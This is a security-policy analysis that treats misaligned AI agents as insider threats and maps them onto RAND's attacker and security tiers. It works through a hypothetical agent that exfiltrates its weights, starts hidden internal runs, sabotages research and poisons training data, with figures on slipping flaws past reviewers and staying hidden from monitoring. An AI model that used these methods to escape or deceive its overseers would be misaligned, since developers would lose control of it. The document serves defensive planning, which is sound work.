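The simplest option is to place a misaligned model alongside disloyal staff. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares human spies with models that scheme against their developer. It counts both as insider threats because, unlike hackers, they are authorised users who misuse their privileges. Martin and Mercer's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that some methods for managing human insiders also work for "artificial insiders". They make their definition of an insider fit AI by changing only the word "person" to "entity".

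Pistillo and colleagues call misalignment risk and insider risk functionally indistinguishable. They match misbehaviour seen in experiments to categories that US government insider programmes already use. A model that secretly reported its employer to outsiders could commit an unauthorised disclosure if the report contained classified information. Tampering with a task could count as virtual sabotage, and a model that copied out its own weights could be stealing government or contractor property. They add that a model that misbehaves in a controlled experiment won't necessarily behave the same way in use.

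RAND places human insiders in OC3, so a model that poses the same risk seems to belong there too. This is an inference, because Pistillo and colleagues write about government agencies and their contractors and don't assign a tier.

Their own examples of human insiders show that comparing a model to an insider points to OC3 only if the model has no sponsor. Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco who denied the city administrative control over parts of its network, resembles the lone employee in OC3. But Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence to a foreign state, had that state's support.

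The number of copies is another difficulty, because OC3 allows for only ten people. If q and u in the earlier formula for labour are both 0.5, ten agents running without a break would supply the labour of 10.5 people. If they could divert only 4 per cent of their time, it would take about 240 agents to supply the labour of ten. A large developer can easily run more than that, and its model would then have an employee's access but more labour than OC3 includes.

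OC3 is still a useful starting point because it directs attention to access, and developers can adapt existing insider programmes. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind treats the agents it runs internally as potential insider threats. However, the company has not yet made this approach part of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks.

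### A distinct insider, with defences shared with states

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) put misaligned models in a separate class in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote this preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. About 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI developers, contribute to the task force's technical work.

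The draft's primary adversaries are states running OC5 operations. It also covers misaligned or compromised models that might sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves, and calls them "a distinct form of insider threat". According to the draft, the defences against such models "substantially overlap" with those against states. The March 2026 version contains no measures specific to misaligned models, but Thiergart and colleagues expect later versions to deal with them more directly.

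There is a good case for the overlap, because state hackers who want to steal model weights have to complete many of the same steps as a model trying to exfiltrate itself. The hackers have to run code inside the developer's network, reach the machines that hold the weights, and move a very large file out. The model may already have completed the early steps as part of its job. A limit on outbound data restricts both attackers. The draft's goals include protecting the integrity and availability of AI systems as well as their confidentiality, so sabotage falls within its scope.

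But a large overlap can still leave serious gaps. If defending against states took 100 measures, defending against a misaligned model took 40, and the two lists shared 30, a developer that adopted every measure against states would have only 30 of the 40 it needed against the model. The missing ten might include the most important ones, because they would address harm the model could do through its normal work. For example, checking that a code change comes from an authorised author can stop a foreign hacker, but it doesn't stop a model whose job is to write that code. The draft doesn't estimate the size of the overlap or list what falls outside it.

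This omission matters because the draft's main use case is a developer close to fully automating its AI research. Such a developer would depend on its models more than any other developer and would probably give them the most access. The Task Force has a practical reason for its choice, which is that its first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. A developer can add software that monitors its agents much faster than it can rebuild a data centre. Still, developers already have agents working on their code and can't wait until 2028 to protect themselves against those agents.

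The draft also groups misaligned models with compromised ones, although the two can have very different resources. A model that a state has secretly taken over could belong in OC5, but a misaligned model acting alone has no state backing. The same defences may work against both, but that doesn't mean the two are equally capable.

The draft bases its building requirements on US government rules for facilities that hold highly classified information. According to the draft, which parts of those rules are relevant depends on whether the developer is worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and "autonomy threats". A building designed to stop theft therefore may not meet every requirement for containing a model.

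### Insider access with outsider numbers

Gekker and colleagues argue that AI systems inside a company combine "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats. They take the phrase from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a co-author of the paper, so the paper is not independent confirmation of his argument.

The argument compares AI agents with the two groups of users that companies usually separate, customers and engineers. A large online service may have millions of customers, but each can do only a few things, and software can enforce those limits automatically. Its engineers need much broader access, but there are far fewer of them, so the company can rely partly on colleagues to check their work. AI agents could be as numerous as customers while having the access of engineers. Automatic limits might stop them from doing their jobs, and there wouldn't be enough people to check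 everything they did.

Engineers could quickly become unable to review every code change once agents submit them too. If a company's 100 engineers each submit five changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, every engineer spends 50 minutes a day on reviews. Adding 1,000 agents that each submit 20 changes a day would add about 3,333 hours of review a day, or 33 hours for each engineer. The company could let agents review one another, but Gekker and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. A second agent is therefore a weaker check than a second person.

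This placement explains why a model can be harder to handle than an ordinary insider even if it is no more skilled. But the placement depends on agents needing broad access. Gekker and colleagues themselves recommend giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for a single task, instead of all the permissions of the person it works for. If developers could do this for every task, their agents would be much less like engineers and more like customers, who are numerous but have restricted access.

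How far a developer can limit an agent's access depends on the task. An agent correcting a spelling mistake needs access to one file, but an agent finding out why a training run failed might need code, data and logs from many systems. If the agent has to request each permission, somebody has to review the requests, and reviewers are in short supply. Developers also have a commercial reason to grant broad access, since an agent that keeps waiting for permission is less useful. Many agents will therefore plausibly have broad access, but this would result from developers' choices and is not an unavoidable feature of AI.

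The phrase also leaves out what makes a model easier to defend against, such as the developer's ability to pause it or test copies of it. Calling the model part outsider doesn't give it a tier either, since outside attackers appear at every level of RAND's scale. The outsiders in this argument matter for their numbers rather than their money or skill. Much of the paper concerns agents that a human attacker or another AI system has manipulated, but Gekker and colleagues say most of the work they propose would also help if a model began attacking without anyone directing it.

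### A separate row with no fixed tier

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists misaligned AI as a separate kind of attacker. The report, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is about keeping AI systems free from secret or unauthorised changes, so it covers some of the sabotage that RAND's study of stolen weights left out. The table gives a shortened version of its comparison.

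| Attacker | Technical capability | Main limits | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Very high | Few limits on budget | Break-ins, recruited insiders, compromised suppliers |
| Human insider | High, because of legitimate access and knowledge of the system | One person's access and expertise | Direct access to training systems and data |
| Misaligned AI | Varies with the model | The environment in which it runs | Direct access to training systems and data |
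| Terrorist organisation | Moderate | Limited money and expertise | Harmful material planted in public datasets |

The misaligned AI and the human insider have identical entries for access but differ in how capable they are and what constrains them. A weak model in a closed test environment and a strong one in the training infrastructure would appear in the same row, but a planner would have to treat them very differently.

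Banerjee and Aarne don't include criminal gangs among their main attackers. They argue that secretly altering a model takes a lot of skill and pays poorly compared with stealing it or demanding a ransom. This is a problem for anyone who uses OC3 to plan for sabotage, because many of the SL3 measures aimed at crime syndicates won't be needed for that purpose if those groups have little interest in sabotage.

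Leaving capability open is more accurate than assigning every model to the same tier, but a planner can't choose protections against an attacker whose capability "varies". A developer would first have to rate each model in each job, and rate it again whenever the model or the job changed. Two developers might rate the same model differently.

The rating also depends on the model staying within its environment. If a developer had rated OpenAI's long-running model as harmless because its test environment blocked outside access, the rating would have relied on a restriction that the model could get around. It would be safer to rate the model first by what it could do if the restrictions failed, and then consider how likely they were to fail.

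The table also rates people and models differently. It rates human insiders as highly capable partly because they have legitimate access and know the system. A model working on the same training code may have the same advantages, but its rating depends on how capable the model is. If its access counted in the same way, its rating might also start at "high", regardless of its hacking skill.

Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to tamper with a successor's training for their own ends, but may gain these abilities soon. Their judgement about agency is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face, although there is no sign that the agents involved were trying to influence a future model.

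Some tampering may also take less ability than this judgement suggests. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A model that produces training data as part of its job could write 250 documents quickly. Passing on a lasting goal would be much harder than planting a simple backdoor, so whether a model can carry out sabotage depends on the kind of sabotage.

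### A threat with no outside adversary

Chu (2026) reviews 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and describes an "agentic insider threat" that needs no outside attacker. The agent acts against people's intentions because its training gave it a subtly wrong goal. Chu compares it to an employee who sincerely believes in a mistaken version of the organisation's aims. The employee appears loyal and does valuable work, and the problem shows only in unusual circumstances.

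This description helps explain why traditional investigations that look for a foreign handler, a bribe or a suspicious contact would fail. It also makes clear that a model can be misaligned without hating its developer or knowing that it is doing something wrong.

However, a model can have considerable resources of its own even without an outside adversary. The survey describes attackers by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence, but for the agentic insider it lists position as "none" and treats knowledge as not applicable. A coding agent working inside a developer has a position from which to cause harm, and it may know the developer's systems in great detail. Without values for position and knowledge, the description could not distinguish that agent from a chat model with no tools.

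The survey's definition also covers dormant backdoors and drift, which need separate treatment. Training builds a dormant backdoor into the weights, where it does nothing until its trigger appears. Drift is harmful behaviour that develops gradually as an agent works in a biased environment, and it can happen without anyone planning it. A dormant backdoor might also arise by accident, but somebody may have planted it, in which case there is an outside adversary after all.

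### Whether testing before deployment can detect it

Chu also claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider, because such an agent, by definition, behaves correctly during evaluation and goes wrong only in deployment. If a test caught a misaligned agent, that agent wouldn't fit the definition. The claim is therefore true of agents that pass every test, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many misaligned agents its tests would catch.

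The survey has little evidence on that question. It reports that none of the benchmarks it reviewed tests for threats that build up across sessions or lie dormant in a model, which fits poorly with its own description of a benchmark covering eight ways to plant backdoors. Either way, the claim that evaluation can't work rests on a definition rather than on tests of evaluations.

Drift best supports the claim. If a model's behaviour changes only after months of use, the fault doesn't exist when the developer tests the model. A developer could simulate months of work in advance but might not know which experiences would cause the change.

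A dormant backdoor is different because it is already in the weights. Black-box tests, which only look at the model's answers, can easily miss it. If a trigger turned up by chance in one in a million test conversations, 100,000 independent conversations would have a 9.5 per cent chance of including it. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take about 3 million conversations. If the trigger were a secret password, even that many might not include it.

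White-box tests also examine the model's internal workings. According to Banerjee and Aarne, they can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss. Chu also lists studying a model's internal workings as a defence against dormant backdoors, which weakens the claim that no evaluation can help. But examining a very large model is expensive, and someone who plants a backdoor may design it to avoid detection. An unintended goal could be even harder to find, because the developer might not know what to look for.

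Artificial tests revealed harmful behaviour in the *Agentic Misalignment* experiments but missed what OpenAI's long-running model later did. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, although failing one is informative.

Chu recommends relying more on continuous monitoring after deployment. That makes sense for drift, but according to the survey, action logs and behavioural monitoring can't detect dormant backdoors, so monitoring can't replace examining the weights. When choosing a tier, a developer therefore shouldn't lower its estimate of the threat just because a model passed its tests.

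### The tier each description implies

The table separates what each source states from the tier a planner might infer by applying RAND's definitions.

| Source | What it states | Tier a planner might infer | What the inference assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and colleagues | The risk is like that from human staff | OC3 | The model has no sponsor, and few copies work together |
| Thiergart and colleagues | A distinct insider whose defences largely overlap with those against states | None, although many SL5 protections would help | The shared protections also cover harm done through normal work |
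| Gekker and colleagues | The access of an insider and the scale of an outsider | OC3 for access, up to OC5 for people | Many copies have broad access and can work together |
| Banerjee and Aarne | A separate attacker whose capability varies | A different tier for each model and job | Developers can measure what a model could do |
| Chu | An insider threat with no external adversary | None | The model's access and knowledge can be rated without an outside attacker |

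Some of the disagreement comes from having different deployments in mind. A company might run five coding agents and have an engineer read every change before it takes effect. Under the same assumptions about working hours, those agents could do the work of about five people at most. Treating them as ordinary insiders would be reasonable, and OC3 would be a cautious choice.

A developer with 10,000 agents in its training infrastructure faces a different problem, even if it uses the same model. If the agents never stopped, they could do the work of more than 10,000 people, and even 4 per cent of that would exceed the work of 400 people. Rating them OC3 would greatly understate their numbers, while OC5 would assume money, equipment and expertise that they may not have. A single tier for the model would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two companies. Each would do better to rate the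 job it gives the model, including how many copies do that job and what they can access.

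## How the placement changes with the attacker's goal

Even in one job, a model can belong to different tiers at the same time, because it could use the same position for different goals. For example, an agent trying to copy itself out of the company needs money and machines that an agent sabotaging an experiment can do without.

### One agent, three goals

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a research agent that can edit its training codebase, the code that prepares data, trains new models and tests them. The model is misaligned and has no outside help. It might pursue any of these goals:

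- **Exfiltrating the weights:** copying its own weights to computers outside the developer.
- **Starting an unauthorised internal run:** getting copies of itself to run on the developer's computers without permission or monitoring.
- **Sabotaging research:** making the developer's experiments, tests or new models worse, or bending them towards its own aims.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) distinguishes sabotage, where the harm occurs while the model is in use within the developer's organisation, from exfiltration, where the model leaves the developer's control. An unauthorised internal run of the model is one kind of what the forum post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* calls a rogue deployment.

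The table compares the agent with RAND's thresholds. For the headcount, q and u are both 0.5, as in the earlier examples, and the copies can divert 4 per cent of their time without attracting attention.

| Resource | The agent | Highest tier whose threshold it meets | Lowest tier that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The labour of 42 | OC3 | OC4 |
| Time | Several months, until a newer model replaces it | OC3 | OC3 |
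| Budget | None | Below OC1 | OC1 |
| Skill | Better at hacking than an experienced professional, but not years ahead of the public state of the art | OC3 | OC4 |
| Outside infrastructure | None | OC1 | OC1 |
| Prior access | Significant | OC4 | OC3 |

A planner can leave out any resource that the attacker's goal doesn't require. The scarcest remaining resource sets the lower bound on the placement and the most plentiful sets the upper bound, so leaving resources out can narrow the range but can't widen it. The resulting ratings are this report's own.

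| Goal | Resources that matter | Lower-bound tier | Upper-bound tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltrating the weights | All six | Below OC1 | OC4 |
| Starting an unauthorised internal run | People, time, skill, prior access | OC3 | OC4 |
| Sabotaging research | Time, prior access | OC3 | OC3, but unreliable |

### Exfiltrating the weights

RAND built its scale for the theft of model weights, which uses every resource the scale measures. The agent has to reach the weights, move them across the developer's network boundary, and find computers to run them on.

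Write access helps an agent reach the weights. Training code loads and saves them, so an agent that edits the code might be able to make it save an extra copy. How much this helps depends on the developer's set-up. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, propose a design that keeps the weights in guarded enclaves and has AI models run their research experiments outside the enclaves.

Moving the weights is harder. RAND assumed in 2024 that a leading model's weights took up terabytes and would grow, a size that makes copying them easier to notice. The 1,000 copies help little, because the same amount of data would have to leave even if each carried out a thousandth of the file.

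Whoever steals weights also needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. An agent that works on the training code probably already has access to the architecture. RAND put the cost of the computing power in 2024 at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, OC1's budget of $1,000 would buy 200 million tokens, enough for one copy to write a million tokens a day for 200 days. The real cost could be much higher, because a lone copy would need machines large enough to hold the weights even when they were mostly idle. The agent has no money, so it would have to steal some or take over someone else's computers.

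The agent's placement ranges from below OC1, because it lacks money, to OC4, because of its labour and skill. The upper end of that range is the better guide to what it can do inside the developer's network. If its goal requires moving the weights out and running them elsewhere, the agent is much closer to an amateur.

### Starting an unauthorised internal run

An unauthorised internal run needs no money or outside machines, because the developer already has the weights and the computers to run them. The agent has to start the extra copies, find computing power for them and keep them away from the monitoring. Since budget and outside infrastructure no longer matter, the lower bound of the agent's placement rises to OC3, while the upper bound stays at OC4.

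The computing power might be easy to overlook. If a developer had 100,000 AI chips, a run on 100 would use 0.1 per cent of them. But chips are scarce and teams compete for them, so somebody may well ask where those 100 went.

A theft is complete once the file has left, but an unauthorised run has to stay hidden for as long as it is useful. If the developer had a 1 per cent chance of finding the run each day, independent of other days, the run would have a 40 per cent chance of lasting 90 days (0.99⁹⁰) and less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting a year.

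A run that stayed hidden would make the agent stronger. Pistillo and colleagues treat behaviours that extend a model's access or help it avoid detection as a separate category, because these can greatly increase the harm it does later. Escaping monitoring does this by giving the model more time for its own aims. The monitored copies can spare only 4 per cent of their hours for those aims, so 40 unmonitored copies working full time could do as much as all 1,000 monitored ones. If the unauthorised run grew to 1,000 copies, it would supply the labour of 1,050 people, and no tier would cover it.

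A developer therefore can't treat the OC4 upper bound as permanent. It applies to the agent before the run starts, and the run could be a first step towards theft or sabotage.

### Sabotaging research

An agent can commit sabotage with the permissions it already has, so it doesn't have to cross a boundary, find computers to run on or hide a running process. It may not need many copies of itself either, since a single edit can ruin an experiment. It needs to be good at machine-learning research rather than hacking, and RAND's scale doesn't measure research skill.

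This leaves only time and prior access, and OC3 matches the agent on both. The upper and lower bounds are equal because RAND's list has so little left to compare, so their equality doesn't show, as it normally would, that the tier fits the attacker well. The list omits research skill and knowledge of the codebase, so the upper bound doesn't guarantee anything, and SL3 protections may not be enough.

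Sabotage can also look like an ordinary mistake. Suppose the agent edits a script so that a few safety test questions end up in the training data. The next model does well on the test because it has seen the answers. A reviewer who notices will probably assume the agent made a mistake, since human engineers make the same one.

Each attempt at theft adds to the risk of exposure, but an agent attempting sabotage can try again if a reviewer catches a deliberate flaw and takes it for a mistake. Suppose the agent submits one deliberate flaw a day and reviewers catch 90 per cent of all flaws. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through within 22 days is about 90 per cent. The 1,000 copies might also make hundreds of honest errors a day, which would make the deliberate ones harder to spot. The agent could still be exposed if someone studied the errors together and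 noticed that they all favoured the same result.

Researchers can test in advance whether a model does badly only on certain work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests in which a model plays a research assistant inside a leading AI company and could sabotage the company's safety research. The tests vary the purpose of the research, whether it would change the tested model or a different one, and whether the model works alone or with a user. Comparing the results can help to distinguish sabotage from incompetence, because a careless model should do badly in every version. A model that does badly only when the research could lead to its replacement is more suspicious.

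### What tampering with training requires

Some sabotage aims to influence the next model rather than spoil an experiment. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into those that make it less capable and those that make it serve the attacker. Making a model less capable is easier, but ordinary performance tests are likely to reveal the drop. A model that serves the attacker might have a political bias, a backdoor or, in the most advanced case, a secret loyalty that it acts on without a trigger.

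An outsider with very few resources can carry out some of these attacks. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, which gave users a way around the model's safety restrictions. Pliny acted alone and didn't need access to DeepSeek's systems. An outsider trying to steal a model's weights would have to break into the developer's systems.

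Outsiders can't control whether the developer's filters remove their text. Banerjee and Aarne give an example based on the Anthropic experiments with 250 malicious documents. If a filter removed 99.9 per cent of such documents, an attacker would have to plant 250,000 of them, or about 287 million tokens, for 250 to get through. The example assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model far larger than any in the experiments.

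An attacker who can read the filter's code might instead write 250 documents designed to pass it, a thousandth of the work. The research agent in this case may already have access to that code, while state hackers would have to get it first. In a hypothetical scenario from Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese operatives steal several engineers' logins and work out how the company's filters operate before they plant anything.

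The agent could also make up for not knowing the filter by writing more. If 1,000 copies each wrote a million tokens a day and diverted 4 per cent of them, the diverted text would reach 287 million tokens in about a week. The copies would still need a way to get that text into the training data, which is easy if the developer already uses them to generate training data.

After pretraining, developers train models mostly on private data, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this data less strictly than public text because they expect attacks from the internet more than from their own staff. Checking the data may not help much. Banerjee and Aarne cite the Phantom Transfer attack, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

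Another route is much easier for an AI insider than for a human one. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes data unrelated to that trait, and a second model picks up the trait by training on the data. This works only if both models come from the same base model. An outside attacker would first have to get hold of a model with the right base, but an agent that generates training data for later versions of itself already has it. The agent might even pass on a trait without trying to. A successor trained from scratch would have a different base, so the method mainly threatens new versions of the same model.

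Having the weights doesn't make every kind of tampering easy. Random changes to the weights cause a sudden drop in performance, which developers can spot by comparing the model with copies saved during training. A spy who has stolen all the weights might therefore find it harder to corrupt the model than an agent that has never touched them but can edit the training data.

Because of these differences, a scale built around theft is least informative about sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne point out that no framework like RAND's sets security levels for integrity. A planner can use OC3 as a label, but nobody has worked out what attackers in each OC category can do to a training run.

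### Secrets that fit in a message

Stealing a research idea can be more like sabotage than like stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an important idea can be short enough to pass on in a few sentences. One of their examples is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They say the mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A hundred words take up about 600 bytes, so a terabyte of weights is more than a billion times larger.

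An agent that can read research notes and send one message outside has most of what it needs to steal such an idea. It could hide the idea in a comment on a public software project. Money, skill and headcount hardly matter, so the lower and upper bounds are both OC3, as they are for sabotage. Larger secrets are harder to move, since a complete training pipeline can contain tens of thousands of lines of code.

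A stolen idea is of little use to a model acting alone. Stolen weights can be run as soon as a computer is available, but using a new training method takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. A state or rival company with all of these could apply the method to several generations of models, so the method may be worth more to them than the weights of any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who can't use an idea might sell it to someone who can. An AI insider could therefore trade a stolen idea even without a bank account.

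### Changing the case

The table shows how the ratings change if one feature of the case changes and the rest stay the same. A single tier means that the two bounds are equal.

| Change | Exfiltrating the weights | Unauthorised internal run | Sabotaging research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below OC1 to OC4 | OC3 to OC4 | OC3 |
| Weaker model | Below OC1 to OC3 | OC1 to OC3 | OC3 |
| Single copy | Below OC1 to OC4 | OC1 to OC4 | OC3 |
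| Read-only access | Below OC1 to OC4 | OC2 to OC4 | OC2 to OC4 |
| Outside helper with $5,000 and a server | OC1 to OC4 | OC3 to OC4 | OC3 |
| State sponsor running an OC4 operation | OC4 | OC4 | OC4 |

A state sponsor changes the tier most, raising the lower bound for exfiltration from below OC1 to OC4. A sponsor helps with sabotage much less than the table implies. The sabotage rating rises because the sponsor can spend a year on the operation, but the agent could already edit the code without a sponsor.

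An ordinary helper with $5,000 raises the lower bound only to OC1. This understates the difference such a person could make, because they could receive stolen weights or a stolen idea. The helper could also be an insider. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* notes that an AI, disloyal staff and outside hackers can cause this kind of failure alone or together. An employee who could approve the use of computing power would help an unauthorised run more than money would.

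The weaker model in the table has limited hacking skill, and an hour of its work is worth a tenth of a skilled person's (q = 0.1), so the 1,000 copies do the work of about eight people. The lower bound for an unauthorised run falls to OC1. The sabotage rating stays the same because the model can still edit the code, though it would probably cause crude damage rather than a lasting change to its successor's aims. Its frequent accidental mistakes would also make deliberate ones harder to spot.

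A single copy of the original model that diverts 4 per cent of its time works about 6.7 hours a week on its own goal, equivalent to about 3.4 hours of a skilled person's work. Over three months, that is about 44 hours of skilled work, roughly matching OC1's several days of work by one person. This is very little time for organising a secret run but plenty for editing a script. More copies help with sabotage mainly if one of them reviews what another has written.

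Taking away write access does more to prevent sabotage than any other change a developer can make itself. RAND's definitions don't distinguish reading from editing, which makes sense for theft because a thief only has to read. An agent with read-only access could still mislead researchers with a false analysis, but to change the code it would have to break in or persuade someone to make the change. Hacking skill and labour would then matter again, so the upper bound rises from OC3 to OC4. It rises even though the agent has become less dangerous, because the tier reflects the resources an attacker can bring to a goal, and the agent hardly needed any when it had write access.

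## Which security controls the placement calls for

A developer that places an AI insider in OC3 would build to SL3, while one that chooses OC4 or OC5 would build to SL4 or SL5. RAND selected the measures in these levels to stop people from stealing model weights. Some of them restrict a model just as well, but others block routes that are mostly unavailable to a model or work only against human attackers. The developer therefore has to check how each measure would affect a model before paying for it.

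### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 contain

The table gives the main measures that RAND adds at each level.

| | SL3 (for OC3) | SL4 (for OC4) | SL5 (for OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Only through interfaces that make copying hard | Separate machines with special-purpose hardware at every connection; confidential computing | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof modules that never release the weights |
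| Data leaving | For example, under 1% of the weights' size a year where users run their own code | For example, 5% a year across all connections, with hardware enforcing the limit | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
| Changes to sensitive code | Approval by two people, and a security review | A wait of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights | As SL4 |
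| Logs | Automated searches for unusual activity, and manual checks | Hardware that prevents anyone from editing the logs | As SL4 |
| Staff | Background checks, with new screening every six months for sensitive posts | Vetting like that for US staff who work with nuclear weapons | Personal protection for executives and key staff |
| Premises | Guards or locks at all times | Guards on every route, and no phones or laptops near the weights | Armed guards, and nobody works with the system alone |
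| Independent layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

At SL3, even authorised staff can't read the weights directly. RAND describes three ways they could still work with the weights. They could use functions that the security team has judged hard to misuse, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer. They could run any code on a server that limits how much data comes out. Or they could work freely in a room with no network connection, which no storage device may enter or leave.

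SL4 adds confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area of the chip. That area runs only approved code, so an agent with full control of the surrounding computer couldn't read the weights. SL5 adds a module that holds the weights in a tamperproof case and allows only a few fixed operations. RAND knew of no such module in 2024.

For an AI insider, the most important difference between SL3 and SL4 is that SL3 lets software enforce many of the rules. At SL4, RAND moves protection at the most critical points into hardware, such as cables that can carry only a limited amount of data. A coding agent might have permission to edit the software, or enough skill to find a flaw in it, but it can't change how much data a cable can carry. A developer whose model is very good at hacking therefore has a reason to adopt SL4's hardware limits, even if the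 model's lack of money puts it far below OC4 overall.

A misaligned model also calls for a stricter test of whether security layers are independent. RAND counts a layer as independent if it should hold even after an attacker has defeated all the others. Four independent layers, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, would all fail 0.01 per cent of the time. But if agents running on the same model maintain the software for all four, one misaligned model could weaken every layer. The developer would have to keep at least some of the layers out of that model's reach.

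### Weight enclaves and signed code

Thiergart and colleagues turn SL5 into more concrete requirements. Their draft standard requires the developer to disconnect its most sensitive network from the internet, but allows encrypted links between sites. This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller networks for the protected models and the machines that train and run them. Each enclave must fit in a single facility.

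Only approved code may run in an enclave. The developer tests each program and signs it cryptographically, and the AI chips check the signature before running the program. Nobody can write and run code interactively in the enclave. Agents run their experiments in the wider network, in confined environments with few permissions, where code can run without a full human review.

Allowing only signed code to run next to the weights works well against an AI insider because it separates the agent's daily work from the weights. An agent can test hundreds of scripts without being able to run any of them there. But a signature shows only that a program is the version the developer approved. If an agent wrote the program and the reviewers missed a deliberate flaw, the chips will still run it. Code signing therefore depends on the quality of the review before it, and no agent should hold the signing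 key.

The hardware isn't fully ready either. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs aren't intended to resist physical attacks. The lack of physical protection matters much less against a model, which can't open a chip, than against a state. Chips also lack a way to stop an attacker from combining approved operations to extract data. Closing such gaps takes years because manufacturers have to design the protections into the chip.

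### How long it takes to move the weights

An outbound data limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Moving them out would take about 185 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, but less than two days at 100 megabits a second.

A thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, and that part of a model might be dangerous by itself. It recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. The table applies several limits to the full 2 terabytes and to a tenth of that.

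| Limit | 2 terabytes | 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 19 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) | 3 years and 4 months | 4 months |
| 5% of 2 terabytes a year (SL4 example) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of 2 terabytes a year (SL3 example) | 100 years | 10 years |

The SL5 limit is a fixed amount, which equals 5 per cent a year only for a 12-terabyte model, so it looks weaker than the SL4 limit for smaller models. SL4's stricter limit would still apply to those models' network connections, because SL5 includes SL4's measures. Several people also have to approve anything that leaves the isolated network.

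Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce their own limit at the edge of each weight enclave, but they don't give a figure for it. They leave the developer to set it according to the model's size and the expected attackers, and they list the right threshold as an open question.

### Limits on accounts and limits on boundaries

A limit on each account's output becomes weaker as the number of agents grows. One of the SL3 options that RAND describes gives each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month and caps the number of accounts at, for example, 50, for a total of 50 gigabytes a month. With the same allowance, 1,000 agents could send out a terabyte a month and move the 2 terabytes in two months, and 10,000 agents could do it in six days.

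A limit on the total data rate across the boundary holds however many copies there are, because they all share the same connection. At 1 megabit a second, moving the weights out would take 185 days, whether one agent did it or 1,000. The limit works even if the developer never notices the theft. This calculation also doesn't depend on how similar the copies are, whereas earlier estimates of how likely a developer is to catch at least one copy depended heavily on it.

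The total share of the weights that could leave grows with the number of sites that hold them. If five data centres each held a copy and could each send out 5 per cent a year, each could send a different part, for a total of 25 per cent a year. A developer with several sites should therefore divide one overall limit among them.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about limits on outbound data. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Both views are plausible for a developer that uses many agents. If 1,000 agents each write a million tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, they produce 4 gigabytes of text a day, or about 1.5 terabytes a year. A 1-megabit connection could carry all of it. But SL4's example limit would allow only 100 gigabytes a year for a 2-terabyte model,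 so about 93 per cent of the text would have to stay inside.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to limit how much output leaves the enclave. The developer could remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer out, or combine many results into one. It could also have the protected model write only a plan for an experiment and let less capable models outside the enclave carry it out. They warn that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. A small but dangerous model would need other protections.

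No practical limit on outbound bandwidth protects a short research secret. Even at SL4's average rate of about 25 kilobits a second, a 600-byte description of an idea would leave in a fifth of a second. Bandwidth limits also don't prevent sabotage, which requires no outbound data.

### Which measures work against a model

The next table sorts the main measures by their effect on an AI insider with no outside help, a grouping RAND doesn't use.

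| Measure | Effect on an AI insider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound data limit | Works as designed | A file of weights takes just as long to move, whoever is moving it |
| Code signing | Works as designed | Chips reject an unapproved program whether a person or a model wrote it |
| Least privilege | Works as designed | A model can't use permissions it doesn't have |
| Confidential computing | Works as designed | Control of the surrounding computer doesn't reveal the weights |
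| Guards, locks and searches for hidden devices | Mostly blocks routes it lacks | A model can't enter a building or plant a device |
| Shielding against leaked signals | Mostly blocks routes it lacks | Someone would need a receiver nearby |
| Background checks | Assumes a human | A model has no criminal record or debts |
| Threat of dismissal or prosecution | Assumes a human | Nobody knows whether this would deter a model |
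| Reports from colleagues | Assumes a human | Copies of one model may not report each other |
| Approval by two people | Assumes humans | Two copies of one model may make the same mistake or share the same aim |

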